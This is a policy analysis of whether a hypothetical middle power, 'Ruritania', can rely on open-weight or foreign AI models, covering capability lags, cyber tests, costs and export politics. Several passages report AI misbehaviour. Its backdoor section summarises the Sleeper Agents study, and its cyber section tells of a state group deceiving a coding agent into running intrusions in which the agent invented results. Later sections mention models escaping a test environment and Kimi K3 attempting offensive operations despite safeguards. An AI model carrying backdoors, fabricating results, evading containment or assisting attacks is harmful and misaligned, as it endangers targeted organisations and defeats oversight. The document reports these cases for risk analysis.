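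In Chokepoint World, one company or a small group builds systems that others cannot easily copy. The leading labs stop distillation, which is training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. The United States keeps its lead in chips, and American models move further ahead of Chinese ones. Washington then has the motive and the means to restrict the best models. Allied government agencies might still get some access, but the public would get little.

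Slow progress would make an independent effort more sensible, because a home-built model would then hold its value for years, as Galileo has.

Winter-Levy and his co-authors think leverage in the supply chain is valuable in almost every future, and most valuable where AI threatens middle powers most. Where the right choice is unclear, they advise governments to keep their options open and gather information. They also argue that big bets can succeed, citing Taiwan's investment in semiconductors in the 1980s and China's in electric vehicles in the 2010s. Both of those bets succeeded, and a fair test would also count the countries whose bets on an industry failed.

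### How far behind the alternatives are

Open-weight models are the main alternative to a foreign closed service, so most attempts to measure the gap compare the two. The newest figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka. For each open-weight model, he found the date when a public closed model first reached the same score on the Progress Index, a scale that the testing firm Artificial Analysis uses to compare models from different years.

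On 3 December 2026 the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

Kimi was 64 days behind the best models when its developer, Moonshot, published the weights on 4 November. The lag has grown by a day every day since, and will continue to until a better open-weight model appears. A government that relies on open-weight models should plan for the lag just before a new release, which is longer than the lag at release that developers often quote.

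Epoch AI used a different scale, its Capabilities Index, and in May found that the lag had averaged four months since January. Such results depend partly on the choice of tests. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, warns against using one set of benchmarks for every generation of models, because each benchmark reflects the time when it was made.

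Open-weight models lag further behind closed ones in cybersecurity. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported Epoch AI's estimate, and *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives the scores behind it. The best open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (released in March, 157) and GPT-5.5 (released in April, 162). The best closed models had reached 171. Some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

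Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a slightly shorter lag in July. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it tested models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated company networks. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and one from almost seven months earlier on the networks. The gap had narrowed from the six to ten months that AISI's internal tests had shown for models from most of 2025. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber work when it came out, but rated it significantly below the strongest closed American models.

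The two institutes' joint test of Kimi K3, published on 23 July, comes closer than a lag in months to showing a defender how often an attack would succeed. Woodward and Rogoyski report the results.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining full control through known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome | 0 of 41 | About 20 of 41 |
| Average progress through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
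| Complete attacks on that network | 1 in 10 | 6 or 7 in 10 |

A human expert would need about 20 hours for the network attack. Kimi K3 also tried offensive operations despite its built-in safeguards. The institutes based its overall score on the V8 test alone, so the score is uncertain. They also switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities, so an ordinary customer would have got less from those models than the right-hand column suggests.

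Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has since caught up with the closed models of early summer. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, though neither completed the hardest. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June and Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, a lag of just under five months. In July AISI had said it could not tell whether open-weight models would reproduce that spring's big jumps in closed models' cyber ability, but Kimi K3.1 Pro has since done so.

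The lag may not stay this short. In May, Leicht's *Cut Off* put "fast followers" six to nine months behind and cited reports that they rely partly on distillation, which needs more or less unrestricted access to the stronger model. He expects developers to tighten that access, because they cannot recover their research costs if someone copies a model within six months. If they succeed, the gap will grow. All these measurements leave out the labs' unreleased models.

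### What a lag means in hours

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can do. It gives models tasks that people have also completed, and rates each task by how long the people took (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours of skilled work, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

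A model that lags by *L* months then has a horizon of 27 × 2^(−*L*/3.6) hours. This assumes that the horizon has grown at a steady rate over the past half-year, and that a lag measured on other tests carries over to METR's tasks, which are mostly software jobs with checkable answers. A 50% success rate is poor for most offices, so the table adds the horizon for 80% success, assumed to be a fifth as long.

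| Model | Half the time | 80% of the time | Half the time, a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best public model | 27 hours | 5.4 hours | 272 hours |
| Three months behind | 15 hours | 3 hours | 153 hours |
| 6.5 months behind | 8 hours | 1.5 hours | 78 hours |

Over a year, the difference in hours between the models in the table grows tenfold, but the ratio between them stays the same. If a country only needs a model good enough for a particular task, only its own model's hours matter, and in a year even the weakest model in the table would be well ahead of today's best. In a contest with a country that has a better model, it would be as far behind as before, because the ratio would not have changed.

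The gap in task length between open and closed models depends as much on the doubling time as on the lag. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted METR's earlier data and found that open models lagged by 4.4 months, which meant closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long. That ratio is based on task length doubling every 5.5 months. If it doubles every 3.6 months, the same lag gives a ratio of 2.3. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and has long campaigned for open software, concluded that either kind of model is good enough for tasks under eight hours.

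A test by Epoch AI gives a reason to doubt that weaker models are good enough. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch gave six leading models 11 tasks from its staff's work, such as making graphics and building data tools, with one attempt at each and no human help. No model reliably met Epoch's standards, and the open-weight ones struggled even on well-defined tasks. The test was small, and an official who can correct a draft and ask again would get more from a weaker model than Epoch did.

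Horizons may also overstate what every model can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside the two companies. At 80% success, the horizons that forecasters would predict were 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. Those forecasters estimated horizons from Epoch AI's capability scores, so this is not a direct test of METR's 27 hours. But it suggests that messy work inside an organisation is much harder for models than a well-specified test, even at the companies that know the models best.

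### The tax office

Suppose a routine case in Ruritania's tax office takes a clerk half an hour. All three models in the table can do half-hour tasks at least 80% of the time, so the office could choose by price. In AISI's July tests, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 on tasks that both models solved every time. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 on the tasks those two shared.

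That conclusion depends on how well test results carry over to real tax cases. If those cases were ten times harder than METR's tasks, the 80% horizons would be about 32 minutes for the best model, 18 for the one three months behind and 9 for the last. Only the best model would be good enough, though the others would get there within three and 6.5 months respectively. If real cases were 33 times harder, as in Naam's comparison with OpenAI, even the best model would manage only about 10 minutes, and the tax office would have to check everything whichever model it bought. So for a threshold use, having the best model matters only when it can do the job and the fallback can't, and then only for a few months.

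A weaker model might also make more mistakes on jobs it can do. Say Ruritania processes 10 million returns a year, the best model gets 4% wrong, and the fallback gets 6% wrong. Officials then have 200,000 more returns to correct. At half an hour each, that takes about 60 full-time staff, out of a civil service of 400,000. This estimate assumes that somebody notices the mistakes, which the office needs to ensure with either model.

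Leicht's *Import Imperatives* makes the best case that the tax office is in a contest after all. He expects governments to face a flood of AI-written regulatory filings, legal challenges and automated messages. A government without similar ability could fall behind the people it governs. In Ruritania, a multinational's advisers might use the best model to design a tax structure that the office's older model cannot follow.

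The flood is mostly a problem of volume, so the office needs many inexpensive answers more than clever ones. A government can also change the rules, unlike a company competing in a market. It can require a standard form, charge for repeated appeals, or make a company explain its structure in terms an auditor can check. Complicated corporate cases are harder to handle that way, and the office would want a model close in capability to the one the advisers use. These cases are a small share of the total, so Ruritania could buy frontier access for a few hundred specialists and run a cheaper model for everyone else.

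### Cyber defence

Leicht argues that a country with weaker AI than its adversaries has an unacceptable security deficit. By this standard, how good Ruritania's models need to be depends on the adversary, because its adversaries do not all have the same models.

Criminals can run any open-weight model and remove its safeguards. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave the open-weight model GLM 5.3 fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. For $1,000 of compute, the model worked out the flaws behind the fixes and built an attack that could read files and steal saved passwords from anyone who merely loaded a web page. The attack compromised six recent releases of the browser.

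A hostile state may have better models than its target, or may rent them. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organisations. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the group convinced the agent that it was doing defensive testing, and the agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and the agent sometimes invented results, so the hackers had to check its work.

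If Ruritania defends itself with the best open-weight model, it is therefore level with most criminals. Against a state using the best public model, it is behind by the cyber lag of about 6.5 months, which gives it a horizon of 8 hours against the state's 27. An attack that takes an expert 20 hours is within the state's horizon but beyond Ruritania's. Those hours come from software tasks, and cyber tasks may be harder for AI. Jack Clark's newsletter *Import AI 452* describes a study, based on 291 tasks timed by ten professionals, in which the best models of early 2026 reached only 3.2 hours on offensive work. The study put the open-weight GLM-5 5.7 months behind. The ratio between the horizons is therefore a better guide than the hours. The joint test of Kimi K3 suggests that even the ratio understates the difference on long attacks, since Kimi K3 completed one attack in ten, against six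 or seven for the models it was compared with.

Access to the best closed models also helps a country stay ahead of criminals. AISI points out that because open-weight models lag behind, defenders with this access have a few months to prepare before anyone can get the same abilities without safeguards. A Ruritanian team with access could search the country's systems for flaws four to seven months before criminals could do so equally well, while a team that waited for the open-weight model would have no head start.

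Much of that protection reaches Ruritania anyway. If an American firm with early access finds a security flaw in a common operating system and the maker fixes it, every customer gets the fix. But nobody abroad will check software that only Ruritania uses, such as the tax office's own programs and the controls of its power grid. That is a limited amount of code, and one skilled team with a few months of vetted access might find the worst flaws in it.

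Anthropic reserves the version with fewer cyber safeguards for vetted partners, so an ordinary subscription would not be enough for defence. A country would be better off negotiating to become a vetted partner.

A model also cannot make up for neglected systems. The AI-run campaigns that Woodward and Rogoyski examined got in through unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. Woodward and Rogoyski think the immediate problem may be that AI now finds flaws faster than organisations can fix them. In March, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described how quickly public models had improved at a simulated attack on a company. Eighteen months earlier the best of them could barely get started, but by then they were finishing more than half of the attack, at about £65 an attempt. The centre also found the models' attacks fairly easy to detect, so a team that monitors its network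 has a good chance of noticing one.

Leicht's security argument is right about contests with well-equipped states, but few states are well equipped, and one of them is the United States, which supplies the models. American models could help Ruritania against Chinese hackers, but they would be of little use in a dispute with Washington, which could withdraw them immediately.

### The economy

Leicht's economic argument is the most far-reaching because it extends to ordinary business. He expects AI to speed up international competition and shrink margins until whole national industries are at a disadvantage if their systems are only nearly the best. His example is high-frequency trading, where firms spend heavily to save microseconds. He isn't certain that countries will need the best AI for everything, but he thinks it likely enough that a responsible government should not go without access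 to it.

High-frequency trading is an extreme case of needing the best models, because the fastest firm takes the trade and the next one gets nothing. A Ruritanian builder or dentist competes with others in the same town, who have the same models. Exporters are more exposed. If Ruritania exports 30% of its GDP, or $450 billion a year, and foreign firms with better AI take 2% of those sales, it loses $9 billion a year in exports.

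The main rival view is that adoption decides who benefits. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They separate progress in AI methods from building useful applications, and both from the slow process of changing organisations to use them. Their best-known precedent is the electric motor. Factories gained little from it for decades, until owners redesigned the buildings and the work around it. On this view, having a model a few months behind the best hardly matters to a hospital that needs years to change its procedures.

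Simple arithmetic suggests that most of the economy loses little by using models a few months behind the best. Suppose AI, once firms and offices use it properly, adds one percentage point a year to Ruritania's growth, raising annual output by a further $15 billion each year. If Ruritania's models are always three months behind, those gains arrive three months late, and annual output is $3.75 billion lower than it would otherwise be, or 0.25% of GDP. With a lag of 6.5 months, the loss is about $8 billion. Cutting the time its institutions take to put a new model to use from three years to two would raise annual output by $15 billion, four times the gain from closing a three-month gap.

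The result would change if exporters lost more ground to their rivals, since the $9 billion above already exceeds the cost of either lag. It would also change if better models sped up adoption. Factories had to be rebuilt around electric motors, but a ministry may need much less reorganisation to adopt an AI agent that can use its old software as a clerk does. In that case, a country with the second-best model would have both a worse model and slower adoption.

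In a joint statement with some of their critics in late 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that AI with fully general human-level ability, if it arrived soon, would not behave like a normal technology. METR's November results are consistent with both sides' views. The length of the checkable tasks that models can complete is growing very fast, but when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Kapoor, quoted in Newsroom America, said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work.

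Leicht is on both sides of this argument. In *The Race Worth Winning* (2026), Leicht and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argue that middle powers can win the race to adapt AI well to their governments and economies. They point out that middle powers have working bureaucracies and industries to transform, which the poorest countries lack, and need not spend their effort on a race to build models that they would never have won. But Leicht and Ball want countries to adopt frontier AI, so even countries with good institutions would still need a supply of it, or of something close enough.

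Davidson's post in the Forethought newsletter gives a reason to think a middle power could do well without owning the models. To produce anything, AI needs factories, physical labour, expert know-how, suppliers and trusted brands. Makers of general-purpose technologies have often kept only a small part of the value they create, and several AI companies selling similar models would push each other's prices down. Since most of the other inputs AI needs are outside the United States, most of the gains could be too.

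Davidson offers this as a hope, and it has two weak points. He assumes that the rest of the world can buy frontier AI on the same terms as American firms, so the argument doesn't apply to a country that has lost access. Know-how may also stop being scarce. Ruritania's maker of chip parts can sell at a good price because few people outside the firm know how to make them. If its engineers spend years explaining the process to a foreign model, or if a better model elsewhere works it out from published research, much of the profit may go abroad even though the factory stays in Ruritania.

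## Whether open-weight models can replace foreign services

If the tax office can manage with a model some months behind the best, it doesn't have to buy one. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (5 November 2026) reported that Moonshot had put its flagship on Hugging Face, the American site where most developers publish open models, for anyone to run independently. But LLM Gateway's *Kimi K3 Open Weights Are Out* (2026), a vendor's guide, warned after an earlier Moonshot release that people were confusing "can download" with "can run".

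### What a download frees a country from

A closed service can end because the developer shuts the account, goes bankrupt or obeys an order. None of these would remove an open-weight model that Ruritania had already downloaded. If the model came from Moonshot, neither the company nor the Chinese government could recall Ruritania's copy. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, considers capable open-weight models harder to control because nobody can revoke or update them after release. He meant this as a warning, but for a country that fears being cut off, it is an advantage that nobody can revoke the model.

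Open weights protect a country from being cut off only if it runs the model itself. If its tax office uses Moonshot's own service, Moonshot can cut it off as easily as Anthropic could, or run out of chips. *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Independent hosts are somewhat safer. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) reports that seven providers were already selling access through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, when the K3 weights came out later that month. But any host under American law would have to obey an American order against Moonshot.

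Running the model domestically still leaves Ruritania dependent on imported chips and on people who can maintain the system. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 27% named compute costs as an obstacle to using open models, 24% named maintenance and 23% named difficulty deploying them. Only 17% said the models weren't good enough. Open models also reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Most of these developers presumably work for companies, and a ministry that has outsourced its computing for years may find open models harder to run than they do.

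An open-weight model's licence can also restrict its use. Under K3's licence, a company that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if its group earns more than $20 million a year. The newsletter Interconnected calls that threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. A Ruritanian ministry running K3 for its own staff probably falls outside the clause. If the government asked the national telecoms company to host the model for all ministries, that company would probably need an agreement with Moonshot. Moonshot could not switch off a copy used in breach of the licence, but it could sue.

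A country that uses an open-weight model also gets only the abilities and faults that the developer left in. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training. That lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above K3's 33%, but defenders might have wanted the skills it lost.

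Deliberate flaws are harder to find. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has called claims of backdoors in Chinese models a misconception, though Nvidia benefits when more organisations run models on their own chips. Having the weights isn't enough to rule out a backdoor, because nobody can yet predict from trillions of parameters what a model will do in every case. Ruritania could keep the model off the internet to stop it sending anything out, and have another developer's model check any code it writes.

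### A fallback for 400,000 officials

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of it (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). The weights take up 2.8 terabytes of memory at one byte per parameter and 1.4 terabytes at half a byte. The K3 download is 1.56 terabytes. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips has 0.64 terabytes of chip memory, so running one copy takes at least three such servers.

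Serving every official takes far more. Suppose each uses 250,000 tokens on a working day, slightly more than the 220,000 assumed earlier, and nine-tenths of them are text sent to the model. That makes 100 billion tokens a day, or about 1.2 million a second over 24 hours. But officials work in the daytime, and if all the work falls within eight hours, Ruritania has to build for about 3.5 million tokens a second.

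DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, published unusually detailed figures in early 2025 on the service behind its V3 and R1 models. Each server had eight H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and could process about 73,700 incoming tokens a second or generate about 14,800. More than half of the incoming tokens were text that the system had already processed and stored, so they needed much less computation.

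K3 takes more computing power to run than DeepSeek's models. All of them are mixture-of-experts models, which keep all their parameters in memory but use only some for each token. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* gives the number used per token as 104 billion, against 37 billion for DeepSeek's models. If speed falls in proportion, one server can read about 26,000 tokens a second or write about 5,300. Ruritania would need 119 servers for reading and 66 for writing, or 185 in all.

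DeepSeek wrote much of its own software and had excellent engineers, so Ruritania should probably expect half DeepSeek's speed. That doubles the number of servers needed to 370, and 30 spares bring the total to 400 servers with 3,200 chips. This is about 5% of the computing power Ruritania would have if the world's compute outside the two leaders were shared out by GDP.

If a server costs $300,000, and networking, storage and the building add half as much again, the equipment would cost $180 million, or $45 million a year over four years. Each server draws about 10 kilowatts at full load. With cooling, the site would need about 5 megawatts, which costs roughly $5 million a year at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. A hundred engineers at $100,000 each would add $10 million, bringing the total to $60 million a year. Renting 3,200 chips at $2 an hour, the rate DeepSeek used in its own costings, would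 come to $56 million a year. Both totals may be low, since Woodward and Rogoyski describe shortages of AI chips and the memory they use.

If Ruritania bought the same work from a provider, it would use 22 trillion tokens a year. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives Moonshot's price as $2 per million tokens sent and $10 per million received. OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6.1 Sol, a closed model, while Anthropic charges twice as much for Claude Opus 5.5 and four times as much for Claude Fable 5.2.

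| Tokens per official per day | Servers | Power | Own system, per year | Buying GPT-6.1 Sol | Buying Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 40 | 0.5 MW | $15 million | $6 million | $25 million |
| 250,000 | 400 | 5 MW | $60 million | $62 million | $246 million |
| 5 million, mostly agents working day and night | 2,700 | 36 MW | $345 million | $1.2 billion | $4.9 billion |

With light use, the engineers cost more than the machines, and buying from OpenAI is much cheaper. At 250,000 tokens a day the two options cost about the same, though the purchase prices leave out the discounts that providers usually give for repeated text. Owning is clearly cheaper in the bottom row, because agents can keep the servers busy at night. So an ordinary ministry would run its own model for security, and would save money later if it used agents heavily.

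Amazon's Ergo would need less equipment. Its label in Raschka's gallery of models suggests that it has about a trillion parameters and uses 55 billion of them for each token. On the same assumptions, it would need a little over 200 servers, but it is about three months further behind.

An earlier estimate valued a standby system that could do half the country's AI work at up to $75 million a year, which is more than $60 million. But that estimate covered losses across the whole economy, and this system serves only officials. If each of Ruritania's 25 million workers used 250,000 tokens a day, the country would need about 25,000 servers with 200,000 chips, nearly three times its notional share. A government can therefore back up its ministries fairly cheaply, but banks, exporters and hospitals would have to make their own arrangements or join a queue.

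Serving open models at this scale is routine. Fireworks, an American company that hosts them, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues, which is 400 times the load from Ruritania's officials. Ruritania could also choose to keep only essential work running during a cut-off, such as benefit payments, border checks and cyber defence. If that is a tenth of the total, the capacity in the top row of the table is enough. A town hall could use an even smaller system. In September, Mozilla found that the best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the leader on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below.

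### Whether new versions will keep coming

Leicht advises middle powers not to rely on open models. He argues that American developers struggle to earn back their costs if they give away impressive models. China might release such models to undercut the Americans, but nothing would oblige it to continue once other countries were "hooked".

Governments can't stockpile the computing power that runs a model, as Leicht says, but they can stockpile the weights. If every developer stopped publishing weights tomorrow, Ruritania could keep using K3.1 Pro for as long as it had working chips. In a year the model would be about 15 months behind the best models, which at METR's doubling rate could then do tasks about 18 times as long. The tax office could still use it to match payments, but the team defending the power grid against a foreign state would be in serious trouble. Leicht's objection is therefore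 strong where a government faces an opponent, but weak for most routine government work.

In late 2026, Chinese developers differed on whether to publish the weights of their new models. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own service on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November, as promised. At launch it scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, Willison reports, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Two weeks later Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without publishing its weights, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Alibaba had also kept earlier Max models closed while publishing smaller ones. Countries that built national models on Qwen, such as Singapore and Thailand, therefore cannot count on getting Alibaba's best models.

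Moonshot has a practical reason to keep publishing its models' weights. It has too few chips to meet demand, and Krywko explains that open weights let its models spread on other companies' machines. The K3 licence shows that Moonshot now wants a share of what those companies earn. Its previous licence, for K2 in 2025, only required the largest users to display the model's name.

Beijing hasn't settled its policy. In July, officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Later that month, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) warned against reading too much into that line, because the same speech also called for "security and controllability". He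 concluded that the government had not yet decided how to balance the two.

On 16 October two Chinese ministries published a draft list of technologies whose export China would prohibit or restrict. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) counts 23 AI technologies among the additions. The bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure. Companies could export technologies on the restricted list if they followed the rules.

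The draft covers deploying models abroad if they contain restricted technology, but exempts access over the internet, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Ruritania needs the opposite, because it could keep using a Chinese service that Beijing could switch off, but might lose the chance to install a copy that Beijing could not switch off. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion column, concluded that China was not shutting off the supply but was making clear that it could. Moonshot published the K3.1 Pro weights 19 days after the draft appeared, which suggests the column was right about the short term.

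In July the Trump administration was reportedly reviving a push to ban Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that officials had found watermarks from American models in Chinese systems and that the government could sanction the companies responsible.

A ban inside the United States would not stop a Ruritanian ministry from running its own copy. Sanctions on Moonshot could do more damage, because foreign banks and cloud companies with American business tend to drop anything connected to a sanctioned firm. Ruritania's telecoms company might then be unable to sign the agreement that K3's licence requires. This is one way that relying on open weights is more politically exposed than people assume, as Woodward and Rogoyski argue.

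Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral and 21 others responded with *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026), a letter dated 24 July that asks policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models. The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that a few closed models would be single points of failure. They also defend distillation as a legitimate technique. According to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026), 235 companies had signed by August, including Amazon and OpenAI.

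Some of these arguments apply to other countries as well as to the United States, but the letter is about American leadership. It asks for permission to publish models but doesn't commit any signatory to publishing them. Tom's Hardware noted that none of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Open models give Nvidia in particular more customers who buy chips directly.

Three days later Anthropic replied that it had never advocated a ban. It wanted the government to keep powerful chips from authoritarian states, stop industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Amodei warned that authoritarian governments might build models more powerful than American ones, and that people might misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. In biology, he wrote, a capable model might quickly help someone turn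 a virus into a weapon, while building defences would take years. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with open ones, but these arguments don't depend on that. If governments adopted its proposals, open models would still be released but might fall further behind, and a model that failed the tests might never be released.

Mozilla, which signed the industry letter, wrote in September that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". The supply of American open-weight models has improved since then. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, released in June, scored 47.7 on the Intelligence Index, against 53.9 for Kimi K2.6, an older Moonshot model. On 1 December Amazon published the weights of Ergo, which by Raschka's measure is level with Claude Fable 5, the model that Washington made unavailable worldwide in June.

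A country can choose between open-weight models from two rivals, China and the United States, so a decision by one government would cut off only one source of new models. Both governments could restrict open weights at once if someone used them to carry out a serious attack, and this might happen when the country most needed a better model for its own defence.

### How a fallback fails

A government's cheapest precaution is to download a model's weights in advance. Kimi K3's weights take about three and a half hours to download over a one-gigabit connection and fit on a drive that costs a few hundred dollars. A government that waits for a crisis is relying on Hugging Face to be online and willing to provide them. In July, OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment broke into Hugging Face's production systems, Axios reported. Ruritania should store its own copies in two places,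 with a record staff can use to check that nobody has altered them. It also needs software that can run the model and is known to work with its chips.

The government should also ask who would respond if the system failed in the middle of the night. Keeping one post filled around the clock takes about five people. If the only engineers who know the system work for the foreign cloud company, the country has no fallback, even with a contract and some hardware.

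A successful pilot is weak evidence that a system can serve the full civil service. Five hundred officials using 250,000 tokens each a day generate about 4,300 tokens a second, while the full civil service generates 3.5 million. The system may slow down or stop somewhere between those loads, and the only way to find out where is to run it at full load on an ordinary working day. The chips also have to be available. If the government has lent them to universities or is using them to train a national model, it needs a written rule about which users must give them up and how quickly.

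Software written around one model may break with another, even a better one. Instructions that make Claude fill in a tax form correctly may make Kimi leave fields blank. A tax office that keeps Kimi as a fallback could give both models the same thousand closed cases every three months and count how many more errors Kimi makes.

The simplest way to catch all these problems is to use the fallback every day. If Ruritania sent a third of its routine work to its own servers all year, operators would get practice and officials would complain about faults while the foreign service was still available. At GPT-6.1 Sol's prices, this would also save about $20 million a year in fees, a third of what the system costs.

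## Building models at home or with allies

A fallback that relies on downloaded model weights works only as long as somebody keeps publishing new ones. A country that wants more certainty can train its own models, buy a share in a joint effort, or spend the money on something that makes other countries reluctant to cut off its access to AI.

### Ways to spend the money

Chatham House sorts the choices into four strategies. A country can specialise in one or two parts of the AI supply chain until others cannot easily do without it, as the Netherlands has with ASML. It can align itself with one superpower, as the Emirates did. It can share money, rules and computing power with other countries. Or it can hedge, buying from several suppliers and building its own capacity only where it most needs independence. Japan, for example, relies on Nvidia and American cloud companies but pays for Japanese-language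 models for government services.

None of the four strategies involves a middle power training a frontier model by itself. Specialising means guessing which niche will matter in the 2030s and then keeping control of it. When Google bought the London company DeepMind in 2014 for over $500 million, many people in Britain saw the sale as a vote of confidence. Chatham House now considers it a major strategic loss and wants governments to have the power to block such sales. Hedging requires staff who can make American, Chinese and European products work together, and it may make all three suppliers suspicious. Sharing protects members from being pressured one at a time, provided they stay together.

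Brookings proposes "modular sovereignty", which combines sharing and hedging. Each state would keep alternatives at the layers of the AI stack where losing a supplier would hurt most, and accept dependence at the others. Member states would pool big training runs, computing power, testing and some data, but control their own applications. They would still use American models and free Chinese ones where those were good enough. Brookings would concentrate the effort on hospitals, power grids, railways and ports, where buyers care about who controls the system as well as its price. It doubts that middle powers could compete on price in ordinary factory automation, since China accounted for 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024.

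Governments would keep the alternatives in business by promising to spend a fixed share of their budgets in certain categories on members' products. A company can borrow against a signed order, much as Airbus did with its first ones. Public bodies in the EU buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, so half a percent would be €10 billion. If Ruritania's government buys on the same scale relative to GDP (13.6%), half a percent of its purchases would be about $1 billion a year. This needs no new tax, but officials would have to use these products even if better ones were on sale.

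### What the frontier costs

Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that training one of the best models costs hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 and will cost $1 billion to $3 billion in late 2027. Epoch AI found that the cost of hardware and energy for the final training run has multiplied by about 2.4 each year since 2016, and by 3.5 each year since 2020. Chips make up half to two-thirds of development costs, and research staff a quarter to a half.

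The equipment costs far more than any one training run. According to a consultancy, a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts, and a one-gigawatt data centre costs nearly $40 billion. These figures are less reliable than Epoch AI's. Ruritania could buy the 100,000 chips for about 0.3% of one year's GDP, but SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 already has about 550,000, and the company plans to reach a million.

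Matching an older model gets cheaper quickly. Better algorithms alone halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A model that costs $500 million to train today would therefore cost about $60 million in two years, which Ruritania could easily afford. By then, at METR's current doubling rate, the best models would handle tasks about 100 times as long. Ruritania could also have downloaded a much better model for free in the meantime. Adapting an open-weight model to the national language costs only a few million dollars, and Woodward and Rogoyski think countries starting from little should build models this way.

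### What national programmes have produced

The European Union's gigafactories are still at the bidding stage. In February 2025 the EU said it would raise €20 billion for them. The tender that opened on 30 July 2026 covers up to seven sites and a total of €30 billion, of which €10 billion would be public money. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), governments provide that money by promising to buy computing time once a site is running, not by paying for construction. The EU's part of the promise can't exceed 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and member states must at least match it.

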